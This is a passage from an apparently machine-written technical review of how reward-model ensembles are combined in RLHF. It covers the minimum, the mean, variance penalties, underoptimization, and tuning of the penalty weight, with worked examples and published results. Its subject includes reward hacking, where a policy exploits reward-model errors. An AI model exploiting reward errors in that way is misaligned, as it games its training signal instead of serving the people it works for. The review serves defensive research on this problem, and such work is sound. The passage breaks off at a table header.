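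| 100 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.77 |

Both variances level off at 0.5 because the shared error remains under either rule, but the gap keeps growing. After the first few members, adding more of the same kind makes the minimum little more accurate but steadily increases its penalty on disagreement. Choosing members with less similar errors reduces the shared error but also widens the gap. With five members, lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the variance of the mean's error from 0.60 to 0.28 and increases the minimum's expected penalty from 0.82σ to 1.10σ.

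Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By their formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent models. The four models may be somewhat more independent than this estimate suggests, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, and they prove that noise in such a reference model looks exactly like an error shared by all the members.

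They also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better and every member were right. A developer needs outside evidence of quality to tell the cases apart. They also prove a bound on the loss under any fixed rule, including the minimum, using two such outside measures. The bound was too loose to be useful when they estimated the error variance from 80 problems, and they estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

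Finally, they compared the rules on 120 school mathematics problems, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. The minimum picked a correct answer on 13 problems, the mean on 12 and the best single model on 9. The one-problem difference between the minimum and the mean could easily be due to chance, and only 3% of the language model's answers were correct. The rules differed more in how much they overrated the answers they chose. Relative to the average score for each problem, the minimum overrated its choices more than the mean did, as did every other rule except a weighted average fitted to the correlations between the reward models' errors.

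## Underoptimization and collapse toward the reference model

Taking the minimum lowers a response's score most where the reward models disagree, and they often disagree about responses better than any in the training data. If this penalty is as large as the response's improvement in quality, training leaves the policy where it started. If the penalty is larger, the policy produces good responses less often than the reference model does.

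### Flat and shrunken rewards

The optimal policy π* is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(R_eff(x,y)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref. If the effective reward R_eff is the same for every response to a prompt, the exponential factor is a constant that cancels when the policy is normalized, so π* = π_ref for that prompt, however small β is.

Suppose the minimum keeps the members' ranking of responses but multiplies every reward gap between them by a factor s between 0 and 1. Since sR/β = R/(β/s), the effect is the same as dividing β by s. A developer can undo this uniform shrinkage by lowering β, but changing β can't restore a gap that the minimum has reduced to zero.

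The worst-case reward becomes flat if nothing limits how bad an unfamiliar action might be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that all policies with at least one unseen action would then look equally poor, so comparing them would be pointless. Its evaluation therefore measures how often each policy takes unseen actions and computes the worst-case reward over the remaining actions. The problem is less extreme with an ensemble because each member gives every response a finite score, but the minimum over just two members can still be flat.

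### Two improvements, each with one dissenting member

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary response 80% of the time and each of two better responses, p and q, 10% of the time. Member 1 scores only p above the ordinary response, and member 2 scores only q above it. The last two columns show the optimal policies at β = 1.

| Response | Reference | Member 1 | Member 2 | Minimum | Mean | Policy trained on the minimum | Policy trained on the mean |
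|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| p | 0.10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| q | 0.10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Neither member rates p or q below the ordinary response, yet training on the minimum doesn't change the policy. If each dissenting score is −1 instead of 0, the minimum is −1 for both p and q, and the policy becomes about (0.92, 0.04, 0.04). It gives the two better responses less than half as often as the reference model does. The mean of the same scores is 0.5 for both, which still moves the policy towards them, to about (0.71, 0.15, 0.15).

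A cautious rule that kept to what already works would not cause this narrowing. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) analyses such a rule, a worst-case rule for assigning treatments when the data only places a treatment's effect within an interval. The rule measures every change from an existing baseline. It assumes the lowest effect in the interval when a change treats more people, and the highest when it treats fewer. If the interval contains zero, either change could do harm, so the rule keeps the baseline. In the second version of the example, p's advantage over the ordinary response lies between −1 and 2, so this rule would leave p at 0.10. The minimum cuts it to 0.04 because it uses p's low score even when the policy is making p less likely.

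Under both reward models, the policy trained on the minimum has an average score of 0.04, lower than the reference model's 0.1 · 2 − 0.1 · 1 = 0.10.

### The expected minimum and the minimum of expected rewards

That can happen because WCO takes the minimum for each response and only then averages over responses. A developer could instead average each member's scores first and take the lowest average:

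- Expected minimum: E[min over i of R_i(x,y)]
- Minimum of expected rewards: min over i of E[R_i(x,y)]

The average of the minimum reward across members never exceeds the lowest of the members' average rewards. For every response and every member j, min over i of R_i(x,y) ≤ R_j(x,y). Averaging both sides over the policy's responses gives E[min R_i] ≤ E[R_j]. This is true for every j, including the member with the lowest average, so E[min R_i] ≤ min E[R_i]. The two are equal only if one member has the lowest score, or ties for it, on every response the policy produces.

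The original p and q show how much the expected minimum can differ from the minimum of expected rewards. A policy that gives p half the time and q half the time has an expected minimum of 0, because each response gets a 0 from one of the members. Each member's average reward is ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1, so the minimum of expected rewards is 1.

Research on robust reinforcement learning describes the same difference through an imagined adversary who picks the reward function. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) compares an adversary who can choose the worst reward separately in each situation with one who must choose a single reward function for all of them. It shows that the standard step-by-step algorithm effectively assumes the first adversary even when the uncertainty is of the second kind, which can make its solution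 overly conservative. The separate choices simplify computation, but Gadot and colleagues see no practical reason for them. When the adversary has one overall budget, the penalty depends on how often the policy takes each action. In one version, an even split between two responses carries 71% of the penalty for always giving the same one. The mixture of p and q benefits similarly, since no single member scores both low.

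Gadot and colleagues also prove that the adversary and the policy can choose in either order without changing the result, provided the set of possible rewards is convex. The same argument works with a KL penalty. If the adversary first fixes a weight w_i for each member, the best reply is the usual optimal policy for the reward Σ w_i R_i. Maximizing the minimum of expected rewards is therefore equivalent to training on a weighted mean, with the same weights for every response. In the example, both weights are ½ by symmetry, so the policy is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the same as for the mean.

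The milder objective, the minimum of expected rewards, gives less protection against overrated responses. Suppose p and q are two bad responses, each of which one member overrates by 2 points. The scores are the same as in the table, but now the expected minimum correctly keeps p and q at 10%, while the minimum of expected rewards doubles the share of both. Coste and colleagues use the expected minimum, taking the lowest score each time they reward the policy. Barla and colleagues also use it in PEPO, which takes the minimum of its centred rewards before averaging.

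### Max-min training over groups of people

The minimum of expected rewards is the usual choice when the reward models represent different groups of people. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort annotators into groups with similar preferences and fit one reward model to each. In every round of training, the algorithm estimates each group's average reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest average, and takes a PPO step to increase that group's reward. The motive is fairness. The reward models can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the groups have different preferences that the policy should respect.

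In one test, with GPT-4 standing in for the annotators, the resulting policy beat the model it started from in 57.8% of comparisons judged by one group's preferences and 55.6% of those judged by the other's. A policy trained on a single reward model won 56.0% and 45.0% when the first group outnumbered the second ten to one in the reward model's training data, and 55.9% and 52.6% when the groups were equally represented. The test used 50 prompts, so the first policy's advantage over the one trained with balanced data may be due to chance.

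Offsets can still decide which member sets the minimum, and the published algorithm has no step for aligning the groups' zero points. In the original p and q example, a policy trained on member 1 alone at β = 1 is about (0.49, 0.45, 0.06). If we add an offset C to member 2's scores, this policy's average score is 0.90 under member 1 and 0.12 + C under member 2. Once C exceeds 0.78, member 1 has the lower average even under this policy, and the second group has no influence on the result. With the expected minimum, C would have to reach 2 for member 1 to set the minimum on every response.

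The remedy is simpler than for WCO, however, because the objective averages over prompts as well as responses. Offsets that vary from prompt to prompt therefore matter only through their average. Subtracting each group's average score for the reference model's responses removes this average offset, and the policy then maximizes the smallest improvement over the reference model. Using scores with the same bounds for every group also helps. *APPA* (2026), for example, gives each group a score from 0 to 1 on every test question, averages over the questions, and reports the lowest average.

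The group whose reward sets the minimum may also have the least reliable reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that as a minority's share of the annotators falls, MaxMin-RLHF produces responses that suit the minority less and less. The objective prioritizes that group's reward, but there is little data for learning the group's preferences.

### Mixing the worst case with a nominal reward

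Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, set out to keep the protection of the worst case without its conservatism. They maximize

w · J_nominal + (1 − w) · J_robust,

where J_nominal is the ordinary objective for one trusted reward function, J_robust is the objective for the worst reward function in a set, and w sets the balance. (They write λ for w.) They expected the worst case alone to give mediocre results everywhere and to depend too heavily on how well the set describes the real uncertainty. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) proposes a similar mix of average and worst-group loss, for a similar reason.

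Their ensemble has five heads on one shared network, each trained on a different fifth of the data. Each head outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, from which the method draws the reward. The nominal reward for a response is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. To set the training targets, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model first estimates the probability P that the preferred response in a pair would win. The heads then learn to score that response a · (P − ½) and the other one −a · (P − ½), for a fixed a. The two targets add up to zero, so training centres every pair, as the penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues does. The targets also give the heads a common range. Mismatched offsets and scales should therefore have little effect on the results.

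Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with PPO for 800 steps at six values of w. The table shows average accuracy on 15 benchmarks, calculated from the paper's published scores. The model averaged 62.8% before training.

| w | 0 (worst case only) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 (nominal only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 63.1% | 63.1% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| 800 steps | 64.0% | 64.0% | 64.1% | 63.9% | 63.7% | 63.0% |

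After 200 steps, the worst case alone had gained less than half as much as the best mix. By 800 steps it had nearly caught up, and it was a full point ahead of the nominal reward. Using only the worst case slowed improvement here, but it didn't hold the policy at its starting point. All the gaps are small. The averages leave out a sixteenth benchmark, EQ-Bench, because its two published scores for the same untrained model differ by 3.2 points. The benchmarks also mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so a policy could have failed to improve in helpfulness or style without lowering these scores.

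In a separate comparison, training on the lowest head's score did better than training on the highest on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and worse on three. On some tasks, the policy trained on the lowest score improved more slowly at first, but the one trained on the highest score later declined. Training on the mean score gave results between the two, and performance tended to decline after 800 steps.

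It isn't clear which of the two minimum objectives produced these results. The printed formula for J_robust takes the minimum of expected rewards. However, the discussion describes choosing the minimum reward, and the analysis of underscoring compares individual scores. One reading would double the share of the better responses on p and q, while the other would change nothing.

Yan and colleagues also considered ensemble members built from five different language models, whose scores had standard deviations from 2.6 to 4.5. The most accurate member averaged 6.7 on a common dataset, while the others averaged between −1.0 and 2.0, so without normalization its score would rarely have been the minimum. They propose standardizing each model's scores over that dataset, but they did not train a policy this way.

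### Whether stability is a merit

Yan and colleagues explain why taking the minimum helps by first considering a constant reward. PPO updates the policy using each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turns out than expected. If every response earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and so is the gradient. In practice, PPO's estimates of expected reward are imperfect early in training, so the policy drifts, but the KL penalty eventually pulls it back to the reference model. Yan and colleagues argue that taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards and brings training closer to this constant case, which makes it more stable when the reward models are poor.

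As a test, they replaced the heads' scores with random numbers and trained for 200 steps. Almost all benchmark scores fell. The drop was largest with a single random reward, smaller with the minimum of the random rewards, and smallest with a constant reward of zero.

The argument is sound for random rewards, since a policy can learn nothing useful from them and should stay at the reference model. But a constant reward is equally stable when the members' scores contain good information, and then the stability is underoptimization. The narrowing doesn't favour the minimum over the mean either, because with random scores like these, the mean of the heads varies less than their minimum. If narrower rewards were the whole benefit, a developer could get it from a single reward model by raising β.

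Taking the minimum is worthwhile only if it shrinks the gaps caused by errors more than those caused by quality. The comparison of the lowest and highest heads is better evidence of this than the random test, because those heads were trained on real preferences. Yan and colleagues suggest that a prompt usually has several good answers, so a policy that misses one can find another, whereas following an overrated answer makes the policy worse. They say this explanation still needs testing.

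Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the selectivity into a single reward model. They fine-tune it to fit the comparison data while minimizing the score of its best-of-n policy relative to that of a reference policy. A flat reward would bring the relative score to zero but raise the loss to 0.69 per comparison, so fitting the data keeps the reward from going flat. On a summarization task, best-of-n with the fine-tuned reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. A PPO policy trained on the new reward with no KL penalty moved far from the reference model and still performed well. They conclude that the usual KL penalty is too pessimistic about some distant policies.

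*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) disputes the common assumption that a policy kept closer to the reference model during training on fixed data will behave better when it later learns online. For reasoning models, it reports that conservative training amplified reward hacking, the exploitation of reward errors, once the policy reached unfamiliar outputs. The conservatism came from a stronger pull towards the reference model, not from a minimum over reward models, so the result bears only indirectly on WCO.

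### Telling underoptimization from justified caution

A developer can't tell from the members' scores whether p and q are improvements or exploits, and so needs an outside measure of quality, such as human judgements or a stronger reward model that wasn't used in training.

KL divergence from the reference model is the easiest quantity to check, but it is easy to misread. A value near zero can mean that the reward is flat or that the policy is rightly ignoring noise. A larger value does not prove that the policy has improved. In the version of the example with dissenting scores of −1, the policy trained on the minimum moves away from the better responses, yet its KL divergence is 0.05, twice that of the policy trained on the mean. In real training, the policy also drifts a little under a constant reward, so a run with all rewards set to zero gives a useful baseline.

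A more informative test is to save checkpoints from a run on the minimum and a run on the mean, then compare their independently measured quality at equal KL from the reference model. If quality is the same, the minimum is acting like a larger β. If the minimum gives better responses, it is screening out errors, and its caution is at least partly justified. The developer should also check whether the mean's quality was still rising at the KL where the minimum run settled. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n, a policy that stops at a quarter of the optimal KL gets 75% of the available gain.

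Counting how often each member sets the minimum can reveal one that sets it nearly every time, but an even split doesn't rule out a problem. The split is even in the p and q example, where member 2 sets the minimum on p, member 1 sets it on q, and they tie on the ordinary response. It helps to look only at responses that the outside measure rates above the reference model's usual answer, and to count how often the minimum fails to rise and which member is responsible. If one member accounts for most of these cases, it makes sense to have people review its low scores first.

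Finally, the developer can repeat the run with a lower β. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the ordinary response at three values of the dissenting score for p and q.

| Dissenting score | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 60% | 3% |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| −1 | 92% | 97% | over 99.9% |

In the first row, the minimum has only shrunk the gaps, and a lower β restores the policy's movement away from the reference model. If outside quality rises as well, the original run was underoptimized, but if it falls, the caution was justified, at least at that distance. In the second row, changing β makes no difference, and the developer has to change the combination rule or the members. In the third row, lowering β makes the result worse if p and q really are better, because the policy moves away from them faster.

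## How strong the uncertainty penalty should be

Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) lets a developer set how cautious to be with λ, the weight on the variance of the ensemble members' scores. But a λ that suits one ensemble can be much too high or too low for another, and a large enough λ makes UWO more pessimistic than taking the minimum score.

### Why λ depends on the units

Variance has squared units. If every member's scores double, their mean doubles but their variance quadruples. More generally, multiplying all the scores by a factor a turns the UWO score into

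a · mean − λ · a² · variance = a · (mean − λa · variance).

The factor a in front does not affect the ranking of responses, so the ranking changes as if the developer had multiplied λ by a. To keep the original ranking, the developer would have to divide λ by a.

Suppose two members score response A 2 and 3, and response B 1.5 and 5.5. A has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while B has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The last two columns show a different rule, which subtracts half the standard deviation from the mean.

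| Scores | λ | UWO for A | UWO for B | Standard-deviation rule for A | Standard-deviation rule for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 2.45 | **2.70** | 2.25 | **2.50** |
| Doubled | 0.2 | **4.80** | 3.80 | 4.50 | **5.00** |
| Doubled | 0.1 | 4.90 | **5.40** | 4.50 | **5.00** |

Doubling the scores makes UWO switch from B to A, and halving λ switches it back. The standard-deviation rule picks B throughout, because the standard deviation is in the same units as the mean. The minimum keeps its ranking for the same reason.

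Reward scales can differ greatly between ensembles. If two ensembles differed as much as the two Skywork models that Christian and colleagues tested, a λ of 0.5 for the ensemble with the narrower scale would correspond to about 0.15 for the wider one. Training length can also affect scale. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trains separate reward models for three epochs and a single model with several heads for one epoch, and cites a difference in reward scales as one reason for plotting its comparisons in two graphs.

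A standard-deviation penalty can still be too strong. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) tested standard-deviation and variance penalties in best-of-n sampling with weights up to 30, and found that large weights hurt results more with the standard deviation. But the same weight can produce penalties of different sizes. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a weight of 30 subtracts 3 points with the standard-deviation penalty and 0.3 with the variance penalty. The variance penalty may have hurt results less simply because it was smaller.

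### Deriving λ from the KL penalty

Hahami and colleagues propose a way to set λ without tuning it. They start from a probability distribution p over the reward r that a response might deserve. An imagined adversary replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

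The solution uses the same step as the derivation of the optimal policy. Writing r as −β log exp(−r/β) and combining it with the KL term gives

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

where Q* is proportional to p · exp(−r/β). The first term is zero when Q equals Q*, so the effective reward is

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability, and the formula becomes the soft minimum with γ = 1/β. It connects all three of the usual rules:

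- **As β grows,** changing p becomes too expensive for the adversary. exp(−r/β) is then close to 1 − r/β, and the effective reward approaches the mean.
- **As β approaches 0,** the lowest score dominates the average. With k members, the effective reward is never more than β log k above the minimum, so it converges to the minimum.
- **If p is normal** with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is UWO with λ = 1/(2β).

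This λ has the right units. If all the scores double and the developer doubles β to keep the KL penalty equally strong relative to the rewards, 1/(2β) halves, as the earlier example requires.

The paper is theoretical and does not test the formula in training. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's coefficient equal to that of the policy's KL penalty only for simplicity. If the adversary's coefficient is instead cβ, then λ = 1/(2cβ), and c is a new setting to choose.

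If the same β is used for both, a developer who lowers it so that the policy can improve more also makes the reward more pessimistic. In the optimal policy, the mean reward is divided by β and the variance by 2β². Suppose response B's mean and variance are both one higher than A's. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of B against A by 1.6. At β = 0.5, it leaves them unchanged, and at β = 0.25, it multiplies them by 0.02.

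This formula gives a much larger penalty than settings that have worked in practice. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 in PPO runs with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. Matching their choice would require c = 100.

The same paper also derives an effective reward whose uncertainty term has the opposite sign, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which for a normal distribution is μ + σ²/(2β). This version has no adversary and averages over the possible rewards inside the exponential, which raises the value of uncertain responses. The penalty therefore comes from the decision to guard against the worst case, not from uncertainty about the reward alone.

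### Errors in the variance itself

Even with the right λ, the penalty depends on an estimate of σ² from a few scores. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimate from k members at √(2/(k − 1)), or about 71% for five members. For ten members the formula gives 47%. If the true variance is 1 and λ is 0.5, the penalty should be 0.5 points, but with five members it will typically be off by about 0.35.

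A larger penalty weight λ amplifies the noise in the estimated variance. For five members with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the noise in the mean is about 0.45σ and the noise in the penalty is about 0.71λσ². Once λσ exceeds 0.63, chance differences in the estimated variance affect the ranking more than chance differences in the mean. Best-of-n sampling would tend to select responses whose variance the ensemble happens to underestimate.

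The variance estimate can also be consistently too low, because it misses errors that all the members share. If it captures only a quarter of the real variance, λ has to be four times as large to compensate. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may already correct for this, and say that calibration is essential if a developer uses 1/(2β) instead.

### When UWO is more pessimistic than the minimum

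Suppose eight of ten members score a response 1 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64, so the UWO score is 0.6 − 0.64λ. At λ = 2.5 this equals the lowest member's score, −1, and at any larger λ it is below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1 when they estimate variance, which raises the variance to 0.71 and lowers this threshold for λ to 2.25. The table compares UWO at λ = 1/(2β) with the exact effective reward.

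| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact effective reward | UWO | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.28 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.23 | −0.04 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.68 | −1.00 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.84 | −2.60 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −0.98 | −31.40 | −1 |

The exact formula approaches −1 but never goes below it. UWO goes below −1 because it treats the scores as normally distributed, and a normal distribution with this mean and variance includes rewards far below −1. Hahami and colleagues plot the same effect for an ensemble split eight to two. They still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few members cannot give good estimates of the finer features of the distribution that the exact formula uses.

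Overshooting can change which response ranks higher. If all ten members score a second response −1, its variance is 0, so its UWO score is −1 at any λ. At λ = 5, UWO ranks this second response above the first, even though eight members score the first two points higher and none scores it lower.

This happens because raising one member's score can lower the UWO score. A small increase δ in R_i raises the mean by δ/k and the variance by 2δ(R_i − mean)/k, so the UWO score falls if R_i is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. This helps protect against an exploit when only one member gives a high score. In the example, however, the eight majority members are each 0.4 above the mean, so once λ exceeds 1.25, a small rise in any one of their scores lowers the response's UWO score. The minimum and the soft minimum never fall when a member's score rises.

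A developer can check from the scores alone whether the penalty could overshoot, pushing the UWO score below the minimum. The variance is at most (highest score − mean) × (mean − lowest score), so the UWO score cannot fall below the minimum while λ × (highest score − mean) is at most 1. The developer can also prevent overshooting by using the larger of the UWO score and the minimum.

If five ensemble members have independent, normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is 1.16σ below the mean, while UWO subtracts 0.8λσ² from the mean on average. The two penalties are equal at σ = 1.45/λ, which is 2.9 points for λ = 0.5 and 14.5 points for λ = 0.1. UWO penalizes less than the minimum when σ is below this value and more when it is above.

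### How much tuning λ needs

Coste and colleagues varied λ for ensembles of different sizes, with and without wrong labels, found that most reasonable values worked well, and concluded that λ may not need tuning. A value of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n, and the PPO run in which they tracked the members' variance used 0.1.

A wide range of λ can work. Suppose, for example, that the policy can give a familiar response with a mean score of 1 and a variance of 0.05, an improvement with a mean of 2, or an exploit with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. UWO picks the improvement only if λ is large enough to rule out the exploit but not so large that the familiar response scores highest.

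| Variance of the improvement | Values of λ that pick it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 to 20 |
| 1 | 0.33 to 1.05 |
| 2.5 | None |

In the first row, λ = 2 would still work if the spread of all the scores were five times larger or smaller. The range of λ that works shrinks as the members disagree more about the improvement, and in the last row no λ works. The sweep by Coste and colleagues is what we would expect if their ensembles disagreed much more about exploits than about improvements.

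They also used λ = 0.5 with reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so the value carried over between sizes to some extent. But the members of each ensemble had the same size, data and settings, so the result is weaker evidence about ensembles whose members differ in these ways.

In a mixed ensemble, part of the variance comes from differences in scale. In the earlier example, one member scores each response z and the other scores it 3z. Their mean is 2z and their variance is z², so UWO gives 2z − λz², which peaks at z = 1/λ. At λ = 0.5, the UWO score is 2 for a response with z = 2, but only 1.5 for responses with z = 1 or z = 3. Both members score the z = 3 response highest of the three, but UWO penalizes it because their scales differ. Reducing λ moves the peak to a higher z, but rescaling the members to a common scale removes it.

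Other methods have shown more sensitivity to the penalty weight λ. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), PPO with λ = 0 performed about as well as with a standard reward model, λ = 10 worked best, and λ = 50 kept the policy from learning a stable strategy. The best value is twenty times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues preferred, but the two values are comparable only if both methods measure rewards and uncertainty on the same scale.

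An uncertainty penalty can have drawbacks even when it improves results. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that a penalty eliminated overoptimization on a summarization task and raised the gold score, while the learned reward fell. It suggests that the penalty may discourage the policy from exploring unfamiliar outputs, good or bad.

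### Sensitivity after standardization

Standardizing the rewards removes differences in units, but the best penalty can still vary. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) trained language models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria, and used each criterion as a separate reward. They standardized each reward within a prompt, then combined the rewards in several ways, including the mean minus λ times the variance (they write β for λ) and a soft minimum with parameter γ. When the rewards differ only slightly, the soft minimum is close to a variance penalty with λ = γ/2.

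The settings, λ = 1 and a γ that rose from 0.5 to 2 during training, were chosen by testing a 7-billion-parameter model and then reused for models of two other sizes. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| Mean minus variance (λ = 1) | 0.023 | 0.160 | 0.153 |
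| Soft minimum | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.217 |
| Minimum | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.157 |

The variance penalty helped the two larger models, but the smallest scored well below what it reached with the mean. Most of this gap arose late in training, since at their best checkpoints the smallest models scored 0.172 with the penalty and 0.178 with the mean. The soft minimum transferred better across model sizes. The 7-billion results somewhat overstate how well both tuned rules work, because the researchers chose the settings using models of that size.

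The best setting also depended on the subject. For science questions, they chose λ = 0.5 and a different schedule for γ. They tested individual settings with one run each, and the results were erratic. With a constant γ of 0.25, 1, 5 and 10, the final medical scores were 0.129, 0.015, 0.095 and 0.010. Repeated runs of the same rule often differed enough to hide any trend across settings.

These rewards measure different criteria, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. In a separate test, Montero and colleagues replaced one criterion's labels with random noise. The minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 1.2 times for the soft minimum, so more pessimism gave the unreliable reward more influence. However, they detected no effect on the final HealthBench scores.

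They also offer a rule of thumb for the soft minimum: set γ to twice the average magnitude of the lowest reward, divided by the average variance. In their runs this gave γ ≈ 4.4, or λ ≈ 2.2. Because standardized rewards average zero, this is roughly the λ at which the variance penalty equals, on average, the gap between the mean and the minimum. The schedule they chose ended at less than half that strength. The rule needs no outside labels and adjusts to the reward scale, since doubling all the scores halves γ. They have not validated it as a way to choose γ.

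### Other ways to use the uncertainty

Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by the variance instead of subtracting the variance from the reward, so the penalty for moving towards a response is larger when its reward is uncertain. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies this way on an ensemble's mean reward and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty. A larger reward model scored 5% of the variance-weighted policies below the starting model, compared with 29% of the others. The two groups' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

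The strength of this penalty also depends on the reward scale. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues had a language model give each response a range of scores, and they narrowed the permitted scale from 1–100 to 1–10. Rewards varied 4.5 times as much between ordinary runs as between variance-weighted runs on the wide scale, but only 1.8 times as much on the narrow one. The researchers attribute the smaller benefit to more uniform uncertainty across responses. But dividing all the scores by ten also divides their variances by a hundred. For two equally uncertain responses, the reward gap therefore becomes ten times as large relative to the weighted KL penalty, which may explain part of the result.

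Another approach applies the pessimism to the policy as a whole. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that penalizing each response too heavily can prevent training from finding a good policy. Their method, AdvPO, estimates the uncertainty in the weights of a reward model's final layer, then lets an adversary choose one set of weights for all the policy's responses. As with the minimum of expected rewards, choosing the worst weights once for the whole policy is never harsher than choosing them separately for each response from the same range.

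AdvPO beat a version that penalized each response separately, winning 67% of comparisons and losing 30% on a summarization task, and winning 36% and losing 24.5% on a dialogue task. However, AdvPO also measures the policy's reward relative to reference responses. On the summarization task, it beat a version without the references by 74% to 17%, so the references, rather than the milder penalty, may account for much of its advantage there.

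## What experiments show about the minimum and the mean

In late 2023, two groups tested reward-model ensembles on language models and reached different conclusions about taking the minimum. Coste and colleagues found that worst-case optimization (WCO), which uses the minimum reward, prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning. Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed slightly worse than the other rules they tried and that no ensemble eliminated overoptimization. The measured differences are smaller than these conclusions suggest, and later studies haven't settled which rule is better.

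### How the two studies were set up

Coste and colleagues simulated human preferences with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. They used it to label the better of two answers that a 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated for each of 46,000 prompts, and later to evaluate the final policies. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. As a baseline, they optimized against each of the five ensemble members separately and averaged the results.

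Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two tasks. In Helpfulness, the policy continues a conversation as a helpful assistant, and in TL;DR, it summarizes Reddit posts. A third task, on factual summaries, used labels for single examples. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A fine-tuning ensemble contains five models from the same copy, and a pretraining ensemble contains one model from each copy.

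| | Simulated preferences | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Size of members | 7 million, 44 million, 1.3 billion | 220 million, 770 million, 3 billion |
| What differs between members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 (TL;DR) or 32 (Helpfulness) |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,000 steps, with scores tracked along the way | 20,000 steps, with a separate run for each KL weight |
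| Judge | The gold model that made the labels | A larger T5 trained on the same data, and a prompted PaLM 2 model |
| Offsets | No correction described | A penalty pulling each pair's scores towards a sum of zero |

T5 reward models with similar accuracy on held-out data often preferred different summaries. The 25 largest TL;DR models ordered 71.4% of held-out pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed only 57% of the time if they came from the same pretrained copy, and 40% if they came from different copies. Coste and colleagues also found that validation loss was a poor guide to overoptimization. In best-of-n sampling, the ensemble member with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

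### Best-of-n sampling

With 44-million-parameter ensemble members and clean labels, every rule Coste and colleagues tested raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%, but the mean's gold score eventually peaked and declined, while the scores for worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) did not.

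That decline had little effect on the mean's performance. In prompt-by-prompt comparisons with the answers chosen by the single models, the mean's choices won 57.8% of the time, WCO's 58.3% and UWO's 58.2%. The half-point difference between the mean and WCO is smaller than the variation across the five single models, about one point.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the larger T5 judge preferred the chosen response to one from the original policy. The table shows their results for pretraining ensembles.

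| Task | Member size | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
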